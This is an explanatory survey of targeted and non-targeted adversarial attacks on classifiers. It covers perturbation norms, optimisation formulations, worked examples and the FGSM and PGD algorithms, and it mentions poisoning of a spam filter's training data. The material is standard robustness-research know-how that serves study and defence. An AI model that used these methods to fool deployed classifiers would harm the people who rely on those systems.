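# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial attacks on classifiers and regressors

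## What is an adversarial attack, and what makes one targeted?

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine learning model's input to make its output wrong. The earliest studies concerned spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a simple filter and still leave it readable. Interest grew sharply about a decade later, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks misclassified photographs after changes too faint for a person to notice. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce the particular output the attacker chose.

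The same photograph can be used to show both non-targeted and targeted attacks. Zhang (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, worked through an example from a 2018 tutorial of the same name by Mądry and Kolter. It uses a picture of a pig and ResNet50, a widely used network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. ResNet50 classified the original picture as "hog" with probability 0.9961. Zhang then allowed every colour value in the picture to move up or down by at most 2/255 of the full range, and searched within that limit for the change that would make "hog" as unlikely as possible. After 30 small adjustments the output was "wombat", though the picture looked almost exactly like the original. This attack was non-targeted because the search did not aim for "wombat" or any other particular class. For the targeted attack, Zhang kept the same limit but changed the search to also make "airliner"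 more likely, and the output became "airliner".

### The model

ResNet50 is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a finite set of classes. A regressor outputs a real number, such as a house price or a steering angle, or a vector of real numbers.

A neural classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

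$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability, and that class is the prediction.

A loss is a number that measures how badly an output fits a given answer. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is −log p for the probability p that the model gives to the correct class. The pig's probability of 0.9961 gives a loss of about 0.004, while a probability of 0.01 would give about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each quantity it depends on. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. For the pig, that gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and how fast.

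### The change and its size

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original input x, so the model receives x + δ. Both x and δ are lists of numbers, each with 150,528 entries for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes four ways to measure the magnitude of δ.

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
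- L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

The budget ε is the largest size that the perturbation may have in the stated measure. Zhang's attacks used L∞ with ε = 2/255.

A budget is hard to interpret without knowing how the change is measured. If an attacker changes every value in a 224-by-224 picture by 2/255, the L2 size of the change is about 3. If the attacker instead changes a single value from fully off to fully on, the L2 size is only 1, but the L∞ size is more than a hundred times larger than in the first case. The measure also affects what a viewer would notice. Biggio and Roli associate L2 and L∞ budgets with a faint blur across the whole image, and L1 budgets with scattered, strongly altered pixels resembling salt-and-pepper noise. L2 adds up over all the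 values, so the same ε is stricter on a large picture than on a small one. L∞ does not depend on resolution, and Li and colleagues say vision researchers often prefer it for that reason. Most work uses either L2 or L∞, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026).

The changed input must also be a valid input. In an image, for example, pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after rescaling. Zhang's code limits δ but does not check x + δ, so it could produce a pixel value outside this range. Biggio and Roli prevent this with a box constraint, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each value of the changed input. The same constraint can keep part of the input fixed, which is useful when an attacker can put stickers on a road sign but cannot change the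 trees behind it. Other kinds of data have different constraints. Altered malware must still do its harm, and against some detectors the attacker can add instructions but not remove them.

The change is kept small so that the true answer stays the same. An attacker who swapped the pig for a photograph of an aeroplane would also get "airliner", but that output would be right. Ideally the budget would admit every picture that a person would regard as the same as the original, and Zhang's slides give this as the aim before using L∞ instead. Nobody has a formula for what people regard as the same, but a norm is at least easy to compute and to use in an optimisation problem.

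Distance between inputs can fail in both directions as a stand-in for whether a change matters. Shifting a whole photograph one pixel to the left makes no difference to a viewer but may be a very large change in L2 distance. A few faint pixels can change the correct answer when it depends on a small detail, such as the decimal point on a scanned invoice. Li and colleagues point out more generally that distance between raw inputs may not match what people perceive. Distance is a safe enough stand-in for photographs of pigs with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

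### Two goals, and several names for them

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, illustrate the two goals with three classes, A, B and C. Take an input that belongs to A. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model assigns it to B or to C. A targeted attack with C as its target succeeds only with C, and an output of B is a failure even though the model has made a mistake. So a targeted attack that reaches a wrong class has also done everything a non-targeted attack must do, while the reverse need not hold. With only two classes there is just one way to be wrong and the goals coincide. (For a regressor both goals need new definitions, since a predicted number is almost always off by a little.)

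Terminology varies between papers. Many use "untargeted" to mean non-targeted. Biggio and Roli call an attack "error-specific" if it is aimed at a particular class and "error-generic" if any mistake will do. They avoided "targeted" because computer security researchers were already using it for something else. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in 2006. In the version in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), a targeted attack focuses on a single input or a small set of inputs, whereas an indiscriminate attack can use any input in a broad class.

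Huang and colleagues describe two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter, that show how the security definition differs from one based on outputs. Both attacks plant emails in the filter's training data. In the first, the planted emails contain a whole dictionary of ordinary words, and the filter starts blocking legitimate mail in general. In the second, the attacker knows something about a particular message the victim is due to receive, plants emails full of words likely to occur in it, and gets that message blocked. Under the security definition, the first attack is indiscriminate and the second is targeted. A definition based on outputs would group them together, because both attackers want the filter to output "spam".

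"Indiscriminate" has since acquired a second meaning. Wu and colleagues use it as a synonym for non-targeted in the output sense. "Targeted" also has both senses in the current terminology of the US standards agency, NIST (2025). In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker seeks a chosen class, while in "targeted poisoning" the attacker tampers with training data to make the model fail on a few chosen samples.

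| Source | Attacker wants a chosen output | Attacker accepts any wrong output | Attacker picks particular inputs | Attacker accepts any inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | – | – | targeted | indiscriminate |
| Biggio and Roli | error-specific | error-generic | targeted | indiscriminate |
| Wu and colleagues | targeted | non-targeted, indiscriminate | – | – |
| NIST | targeted | untargeted | targeted (poisoning only) | – |

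For attacks that alter the input of a finished model, the output sense is now the normal one.

### Wrong compared with what?

Saying that an output is wrong presupposes something to compare it with, and papers differ on what that is. Let h(x) be the model's output on x, let c(x) be the true answer, and write x′ for the changed input x + δ. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature:

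- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The output differs from the model's own output on the original input.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output differs from the true answer for the changed input.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the true answer for the original input.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the model has misclassified the input it received. The prediction-change definition can count a correction as a successful attack. If a network labels a pig "wombat" and a perturbation changes the label to "hog", the prediction has changed but is now correct. The corrupted-instance definition would not count this as a success, since it uses the true label, but it assumes that the perturbation did not change that label.

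The three definitions agree when two conditions hold, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity. Initial correctness means the model was right about the original input, so h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance become the same test. Truth proximity means the perturbation did not alter the true answer, so c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region become the same test. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues judge that both conditions nearly hold in practice, because the classifiers under study are accurate and the perturbations are small. This helps experimenters because the error region definition, which has the best guarantee, is the hardest to check directly. It requires the true label of x′, and a test set only has labels for x.

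When the conditions fail, the definitions can differ widely. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition because it is never wrong, but it can have many under the other two. Any input close to a true boundary between classes qualifies, because a small step across the boundary changes both the true class and the prediction.

Diochnos and colleagues also analyzed a case with an imperfect model. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true answer is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. The model has learned a rule of the same kind, but possibly with the wrong bits. Suppose the truth depends on 2 bits and the learned rule requires those 2 and 18 others. An attacker who wants to change the model's prediction must flip about half the bits in the learned rule on average, which is 10, so the model looks robust by that measure. But an attacker who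 only wants the model to be wrong needs about one flip on average. The attacker sets the 2 bits that matter to 1, which makes the true answer "yes", and the model still outputs "no" because some of the other 18 bits are 0. Neither condition holds in this example, since the model is already wrong on about a quarter of all inputs and one flipped bit can change the truth. An accurate image classifier under a budget of 2/255 is very different from this example, and the choice of definition makes little difference to its results.

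The definition of a targeted attack depends on the true class of x′ too. Checking whether the attack succeeded only requires comparing h(x′) with the chosen class, but this assumes that x′ does not really belong to that class. In the airliner example, the change to the picture counts as an attack because the picture still shows a pig.

### When the attack happens, and what the attacker can see

All the attacks described so far, except the two on SpamBayes, happen after training, and the attacker changes only the model's input. NIST calls these evasion attacks and separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training data or the model's parameters. Attacks on classifiers and regressors that are targeted or non-targeted in the output sense are evasion attacks.

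In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters and so compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and must estimate the gradients, search without them, or craft the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the model being attacked.

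## How is each goal written as an optimisation problem?

Let y be the true class of an input x, and suppose the model h classifies x correctly. A perturbation δ succeeds if h(x + δ) is in a set S of outputs the attacker would accept. S contains only the target class t for a targeted attack, and every class except y for a non-targeted attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses a set of this kind to write both attacks as one problem. The norm, the budget and the rules for valid inputs can then stay the same when the goal changes.

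### Three forms of the problem

The attacker wants to reach S and also to keep δ small. The minimum-norm form makes reaching S a requirement and minimises the size of δ:

$$d(S)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+\delta)\in S,\quad x+\delta\in\mathcal{X}$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of valid inputs, and d(S) is infinite if no valid perturbation reaches S. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted version of this problem for deep networks, using the L2 norm and pixel values between 0 and 1. In a stored image, each value must also be one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ignore this restriction during the search and round the result. If rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

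The budget form fixes ε and gets as close to S as possible within it. "Close" has to be a number here, because the condition h(x + δ) ∈ S is either true or false and gives a search no direction to follow. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the yes-or-no goal. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, set out the two goals side by side. With L as the training loss, they are:

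$$\text{non-targeted:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\qquad\quad \text{targeted:}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,t)$$

Switching from a non-targeted to a targeted attack means replacing the true label with the target label in the loss, and minimising the loss instead of maximising it. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) makes the same two changes for attackers who cannot compute gradients.

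The best δ within the budget may raise the loss a great deal and still leave the output at y, so the attacker has to check separately whether the attack succeeded. Even a successful δ is usually not the smallest one that would work, because maximising the effect tends to use up the whole budget. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, make this point about a method that maximises the target's lead over the original class. Perturbations that score worse on that objective may be smaller and still succeed.

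The penalty form puts size and progress into one sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|+\lambda\, g(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in\mathcal{X}$$

The function g is a surrogate loss that decreases as the input gets closer to S, and λ sets how much larger a perturbation the attacker will accept for a given decrease in g. Because g replaces the awkward constraint on the predicted class, the attacker can use ordinary gradient methods.

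*Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020) presents all three forms and states that they have the same optimum for suitable ε and λ. This is true for convex problems but not guaranteed for neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues treated their penalty form as an approximation that is exact only for convex losses. Whether the forms agree depends on the curve that gives the lowest possible g at each perturbation size. Minimising the sum finds where a straight line, raised from below with its slope set by λ, first touches this curve. If the curve bulges upward somewhere, the line can touch only the two ends of the bulge, so no λ gives the perturbations in between. Cutting g off at zero once the output is in S helps, because the attacker then gains nothing by pushing further. With a large enough λ, the optimum is then usually the minimum-norm perturbation, although a gradient method may not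 find it.

### Getting from one form to another

An attacker can solve the minimum-norm problem by solving the budget problem at different values of ε. Any perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so there is a single threshold, d(S), below which success is impossible and above which it is possible. The attacker can approximate d(S) by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Each trial has to solve the budget problem well, because a search that fails at a budget where success is possible will overestimate d(S).

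In the other direction, a single distance answers the question for every budget, because an attack with budget ε can succeed exactly when d(S) ≤ ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this to draw a robustness–perturbation curve, which gives the share of inputs whose smallest non-targeted distance is greater than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d_i>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

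The sum runs over N test inputs, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An input that the model already gets wrong has distance zero. Attack algorithms return distances at least as large as the true ones, so the measured curve can only overstate robustness. The whole curve matters because two models' curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues took models trained to resist attacks and re-ranked them at budgets other than the one a standard benchmark uses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 17 models moved by at least five places under L2. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, all ten models moved by at least two places under L∞.

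For the penalty form, Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest λ that produces a successful attack, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. They tested a wide range of λ values on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the surrogate that worked best, λ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while λ above 1 always succeeded but gave larger perturbations than necessary. When λ is large, the first steps are too greedy, reducing g as fast as possible with little regard for the perturbation's size. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful λ gave a perturbation within 5% of the best that any λ produced, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

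Szegedy and colleagues attached the weight to the size of δ instead of to the loss. This reverses the search, since the smallest perturbation now comes from the largest weight that still allows success. (Their paper calls for the smallest such weight, which looks like a slip.)

### The smallest non-targeted change is the smallest targeted one

Write d(t) for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output t, and d for the smallest that makes it output anything other than y. Then:

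$$d=\min_{t\neq y}\ d(t)$$

The proof uses only the fact that a classifier assigns each input to exactly one class. If a valid perturbation makes the output wrong, the output is some class t ≠ y, so the perturbation also solves the targeted problem for t. Conversely, any perturbation that reaches a target t ≠ y makes the output wrong. The set of successful non-targeted perturbations is therefore the union, over all t ≠ y, of the sets of successful targeted ones. The smallest size in a finite union is the smallest of the sets' minima, which is the identity above.

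The argument holds for any norm, any rules for valid inputs and any model. With two classes, the minimum is over a single t, so the goals coincide.

The identity has a counterpart when the perturbation budget is fixed. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) calls a class reachable from x if some perturbation within the budget makes the model output it. The reachable set contains all such classes, including y. A targeted attack can succeed if t is in this set, and a non-targeted attack can succeed if the set contains any class other than y.

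Carlini and Wagner state the identity in a footnote, which describes a non-targeted attack as a "more efficient (and often less accurate)" way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Their experiments cover only targeted attacks, with figures for the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target. If each search found its true minimum, the figure for the easiest target would be the non-targeted distance. On ImageNet they tried 100 random targets per image, so the easiest of those may be harder than the easiest of all 999.

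"Less accurate" describes the algorithms. The identity relates exact minima, but in practice a search for any wrong output may miss a nearby class that a search aimed at that class would have found.

### The shape of the two regions

The difference between the goals is easiest to see for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

$$z_k(x)=w_k\cdot x+b_k$$

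Class t scores at least as high as class j when z_t − z_j ≥ 0. Both scores are linear functions, so their difference is also linear, and the condition defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The targeted region, where the model outputs t, is the intersection of the K − 1 half-spaces for the other classes. This intersection is a convex polyhedron, which has flat faces and contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Chan notes that the targeted problem becomes a quadratic program with the L2 norm. Standard solvers find the true optimum of such a problem, even with lower and upper bounds on each input value.

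The inputs classified as y form a convex polyhedron, and the non-targeted region is everything outside it. A non-targeted attack succeeds if any rival class overtakes y, so this region is a union of half-spaces, one for each rival, and is generally not convex. If two successful perturbations move the input out through opposite faces of the polyhedron, their average may leave it inside. Chan therefore calls the targeted attack easier to analyse, even though it needs a perturbation at least as large as the non-targeted attack does.

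*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) considers one rival class at a time. It computes the distance from x to each boundary where y ties with a rival and keeps the shortest. Each of these K − 1 problems is convex and has a closed-form solution.

This shortcut requires only that a rival class k reach the same score as y, and does not check whether k also scores higher than the remaining classes. The nearest boundary needs no such check. Suppose a third class j already scored higher than y at the nearest tie, which is between y and k. On the straight path from x to that point, y starts above j and ends below it, so y and j must have tied earlier on the path. That tie would be nearer to x, which contradicts the assumption that the tie with k is the nearest. At any other boundary, a third class may score higher than y and k, and the distance to the tie is then only a lower bound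 on the targeted distance.

### How far away is a tie?

The margin of y over a rival k is the difference between their logits, and it is positive as long as y is ahead:

$$m_k(x)=z_y(x)-z_k(x)$$

In a linear classifier, a perturbation δ changes this margin by (w_y − w_k)·δ. The attacker needs a change of −m_k, so the question is how large a change a perturbation of a given size can cause. The dual norm is the answer for size one. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, a 2021 paper, defines it as:

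$$\|v\|_*=\max\{\,|v\cdot\delta| \;:\; \|\delta\|\le 1\,\}$$

A perturbation of size r can lower the margin by at most r times the dual norm of w_y − w_k, and some perturbation of that size achieves this. The smallest r that brings the margin to zero is therefore:

$$r_k=\frac{m_k(x)}{\|w_y-w_k\|_*}$$

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives the non-targeted distance for a linear classifier as the minimum of this ratio over all rival classes.

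The dual of L2 is L2, and the best perturbation points straight at the boundary, along w_k − w_y. The dual of L∞ is L1. For this case, *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) shows that changing each input value by at most r can alter the margin by at most r times the sum of the absolute weight differences. Moving every value by exactly r, up or down according to the sign of its weight difference, attains that limit. The dual of L1 is L∞, and the attacker puts the whole change into the single value with the largest absolute weight difference.

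The L∞ case helps explain why changes too faint to notice can be enough for images. Suppose the weight difference is 0.01 for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture. Moving every value by 2/255 in the right direction then lowers the margin by about 11.8, because the tiny contributions all have the same sign and add up.

The prediction is ambiguous where the two logits are equal, so a practical attack goes slightly past that point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their final perturbation by 2%.

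### An example with three classes

For example, suppose a linear classifier has two input values and three classes, A, B and C, and the input x belongs to A. The logits at x are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so B is nearly three times as likely as C under the model. The weight vectors are (1, 0) for A, (−2, 4) for B and (−5, −8) for C. For simplicity, we assume that every x + δ is a valid input.

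| Rival | Margin of A | Weight difference, A minus rival | L2 norm | L1 norm | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | (3, −4) | 5 | 7 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |
| C | 3 | (6, 8) | 10 | 14 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/14 ≈ 0.214 |

C is the nearest class in both norms, although B has the second-highest score. The gap between C's score and A's is 1.5 times the gap between B's and A's, but it closes twice as fast. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the ratio as a distance divided by a speed and reports the same effect in ImageNet networks. On two images, attacks aimed at the most likely wrong classes failed, while attacks aimed at the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits succeeded.

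The last two columns give distances to ties. These are also targeted distances if the third class still scores lower than the tied classes at the tie point. The next table shows whether it does.

| Tie | Norm | δ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | L2 | (−0.24, 0.32) | 2.76 | 2.76 | −1.36 |
| A and C | L2 | (−0.18, −0.24) | 2.82 | 0.40 | 2.82 |
| A and B | L∞ | (−0.286, 0.286) | 2.71 | 2.71 | −0.86 |
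| A and C | L∞ | (−0.214, −0.214) | 2.79 | 0.57 | 2.79 |

The third class scores well below the other two in every row. A targeted attack therefore needs an L2 perturbation of size 0.40 to reach B and 0.30 to reach C, and a non-targeted attack needs 0.30. With a budget of 0.25, the reachable set contains only A. At 0.35 it also contains C, and at 0.45 it contains all three classes.

The check can fail, for example if we add a fourth class D with the same weights as B and a logit of 2. D's logit then exceeds B's by exactly 1 at every input, so no perturbation can make the model output B. The formula still gives 0.40, the distance to the tie between A and B, but D has the highest logit at that point. The true targeted distance for B is infinite, and the non-targeted distance drops to 0.20 because the boundary between A and D is that close.

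In the three-class example, the two L2 perturbations in the table also show that the non-targeted region is not convex. Each brings A to a tie, and extending either one slightly makes the attack succeed. At their midpoint, δ = (−0.21, 0.04), A is well ahead again, with a logit of 2.79 against 1.58 for B and 0.73 for C.

The targeted attack on C shows how the three problem forms are related. In the budget form, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.20 can lower A's margin over C from 3 to no less than 1. A budget of 0.30 is just enough to bring the margin to zero, so the minimum-norm solution has size 0.30. If the penalty form uses the squared L2 size, and g is the margin cut off at zero, the best perturbation has size 5λ until it reaches the tie. Setting λ = 0.04 then gives the same perturbation as the budget of 0.20, and any λ of 0.06 or more gives the minimum-norm perturbation. If the size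 is not squared, the best perturbation is zero for every λ below 0.1 and jumps to the tie for every λ above it.

### When the classifier is not linear

In a neural network the weight difference has no fixed value. Its place is taken by the gradient of the margin, which varies from one input to another. Hein and Andriushchenko deal with this by considering all inputs within some radius R of x. Let M be the largest dual norm that the margin's gradient has anywhere in that ball. A perturbation of size r ≤ R can then lower the margin by at most rM, so no perturbation smaller than the following can produce a tie with k:

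$$\min\left\{R,\ \frac{m_k(x)}{M}\right\}$$

This bound is a guarantee for one target, and the minimum over all rivals is a guarantee against non-targeted attacks. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance to the tie once R is large enough. For a network, the bound may be far below the true distance, because M describes the steepest place in the ball and the attacker's path may not go through it. A successful attack gives an upper bound, so the true distance lies between the two bounds.

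M is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko bound it for networks with one hidden layer, and they say the computation grows rapidly with more layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimate it for large image networks. They sample gradients at random points in the ball and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the largest. Their score, CLEVER, is an estimated lower bound on the smallest perturbation rather than a guaranteed one, since the sample may miss a steep region. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) computes the non-targeted CLEVER score as the minimum of the targeted scores over all wrong classes, the same relation that holds for the smallest perturbations themselves.

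### Other success sets

An attacker may have several acceptable targets. For example, someone who alters a stop sign might accept any speed-limit sign as the predicted class. Gambella and colleagues handle this case by letting S be any set of classes that excludes y. The proof of the identity still holds, so the smallest perturbation is the minimum of d(t) over the classes in S. Adding a class to S therefore never makes the attack harder.

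Some studies fix the source class as well as the target. For example, they measure how often an attacker can get a picture of a pig classified as an airliner, rather than how often any picture can be. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define three success probabilities: one for a single pair of source and target classes, one for a fixed target averaged over the sources, and one averaged over all pairs. They weight every class equally so that common classes do not dominate the result.

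Many image systems return a short list of likely classes, and an attacker may want to push the true class off the list. The attack then succeeds when at least k other classes have higher logits than y, where k is the length of the list. This is a condition on the ranking of the logits, so S becomes a set of rankings instead of a set of classes. With k = 1 it is the ordinary non-targeted attack. With k = 2 in the three-class example, the logits of B and C must both reach that of A. The smallest L2 perturbation that achieves this is about (−0.583, 0.063). Its size is 0.59, almost twice the 0.30 needed for a single rival. The non-targeted constraint in Chan's slides contains a misprint that turns it into a condition of this type. It compares the true class with its lowest-scoring rival instead of its highest-scoring one, which would require the true class to come last.

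## How do attack algorithms pursue each goal?

An attack needs a surrogate loss because whether it has met its goal does not change until the input crosses a class boundary, so the goal's gradient is zero. In the three-class example, moving x a distance of 0.1 straight towards C cuts A's lead over C from 3 to 2, but the classifier still outputs A. A surrogate loss changes during such a move, so its gradient can guide the attack before it succeeds.

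### One loss, two signs and two labels

Most attacks borrow their surrogate from training and use cross-entropy, L. With step size α, one step up the loss on the true class y, or down the loss on the chosen class t, is:

$$\text{non-targeted:}\ x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\nabla_x L(x,y)\qquad \text{targeted:}\ x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\nabla_x L(x,t)$$

In code, only a sign and a label change. The directions can still differ a great deal, which becomes clear when we write them in terms of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient of cross-entropy for the true class. Since the probabilities add up to one, their formula rearranges to the first line below, and the second line follows in the same way:

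$$\nabla_x L(x,y)=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y)$$

$$-\nabla_x L(x,t)=\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_t-z_k)$$

The non-targeted step moves towards all classes other than y at once, weighting each by its current probability. The targeted step raises the logit of the target class t relative to every other class, again weighting each by its probability. At the start, most of that weight falls on y because y has most of the probability.

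Cross-entropy also fits the targeted goal better than the non-targeted one. If the loss on the target class t is below log 2, about 0.69, then t has more than half the probability and must be the prediction. In a non-targeted attack, the loss on the true class y guarantees an error only when it exceeds log K, where K is the number of classes. Above that threshold, y has a probability below 1/K, so another class must have a higher one. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is about 6.9, and a loss on y between 0.69 and 6.9 does not determine whether the output is wrong.

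Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example of how maximising cross-entropy can mislead an attack. Suppose two perturbations fit within the budget. The first makes all K classes almost equally likely, with the true class just ahead, so the loss is close to log K. The second gives the true class slightly less than half the probability and one rival slightly more than half, so the loss is about 0.69. Only the second causes an error, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first. Robey and colleagues explain that training losses are upper bounds on the error. Lowering an upper bound forces the error down, which is why training works, but raising it need not increase the error.

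The same mismatch can distort comparisons between models. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always ranks models in the order of their worst-case error only if it has the same value for all correct outputs with the same label and is higher by a fixed amount for wrong ones. Neither cross-entropy nor any other loss that reflects gradual progress meets this condition. In their experiments, cross-entropy and classification error ranked some pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in opposite orders.

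### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as a linear function of the input near x. The best L∞ perturbation then moves every value by the full ε, as for a linear classifier. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, writes for both goals:

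$$\text{non-targeted:}\ x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)\qquad \text{targeted:}\ x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The attack needs only one gradient computation. Under an L2 budget, the corresponding step goes along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images attacked under the same limit. They took such results as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs. Later attacks fool many networks with much smaller perturbations, so the linear approximation is good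 enough to cause errors but usually doesn't find the smallest perturbation that would.

With three classes, one step can miss the nearest boundary even when the classifier is exactly linear. In the three-class example, B has probability 0.114 at x and C has 0.042. The direction (−3, 4) leads straight to the boundary with B, and (−6, −8) leads straight to the boundary with C. The gradient of cross-entropy on A mixes the two:

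$$0.114\,(-3,\,4)+0.042\,(-6,\,-8)\approx(-0.595,\;0.121)$$

The contributions from both rivals, B and C, lower the first input value, but they push the second in opposite directions and nearly cancel there. The resulting direction runs between the two boundaries. An L2 step along it must have length 0.535 before A ties with B, the first rival it reaches, while a step straight towards C would need only 0.30.

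The sign step has a similar problem. The signs of the gradient are (−, +), so the method lowers the first value and raises the second. It reaches B at an L∞ size of 0.286, although C is 0.214 away. A's lead over C grows along this path.

The mixing has little effect on a targeted step toward C, because A has 0.844 of the probability and so the direction that takes the input from A to C dominates the gradient. An L2 step of 0.300 reaches C, which is within 0.2% of the optimum, and the sign step reaches C at exactly 0.214.

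### Repeating the step

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so attackers usually take many small steps and compute a new gradient each time. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel value by 1 per step, on a scale of 0 to 255. After every step they clipped the image so that no pixel value differed from the original by more than ε. Their rule for setting the number of steps gives 20 when ε = 16.

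Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of this method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the non-targeted update as:

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(i)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π returns the nearest allowed input. Under L∞ it clips each value separately, and under L2 it shortens a perturbation that has become longer than ε. The targeted version again changes the sign and the label. (The attack is a descent on the negative of the loss, hence the name.)

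PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and the three-class example shows why that helps. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, the attacker can reach C but not B. If PGD starts at x, every step has the signs (−, +), so the attack ends at δ = (−0.25, 0.25) with A still ahead of B by 0.25, no matter how many steps it takes. From a uniformly random start, the second sign is negative about 45% of the time, and the attack then reaches C. Ten random starts would all miss C only about 0.3% of the time.

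To study the effect of random starts on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. However, they measured cross-entropy, and a high cross-entropy does not always mean that the classifier made an error.

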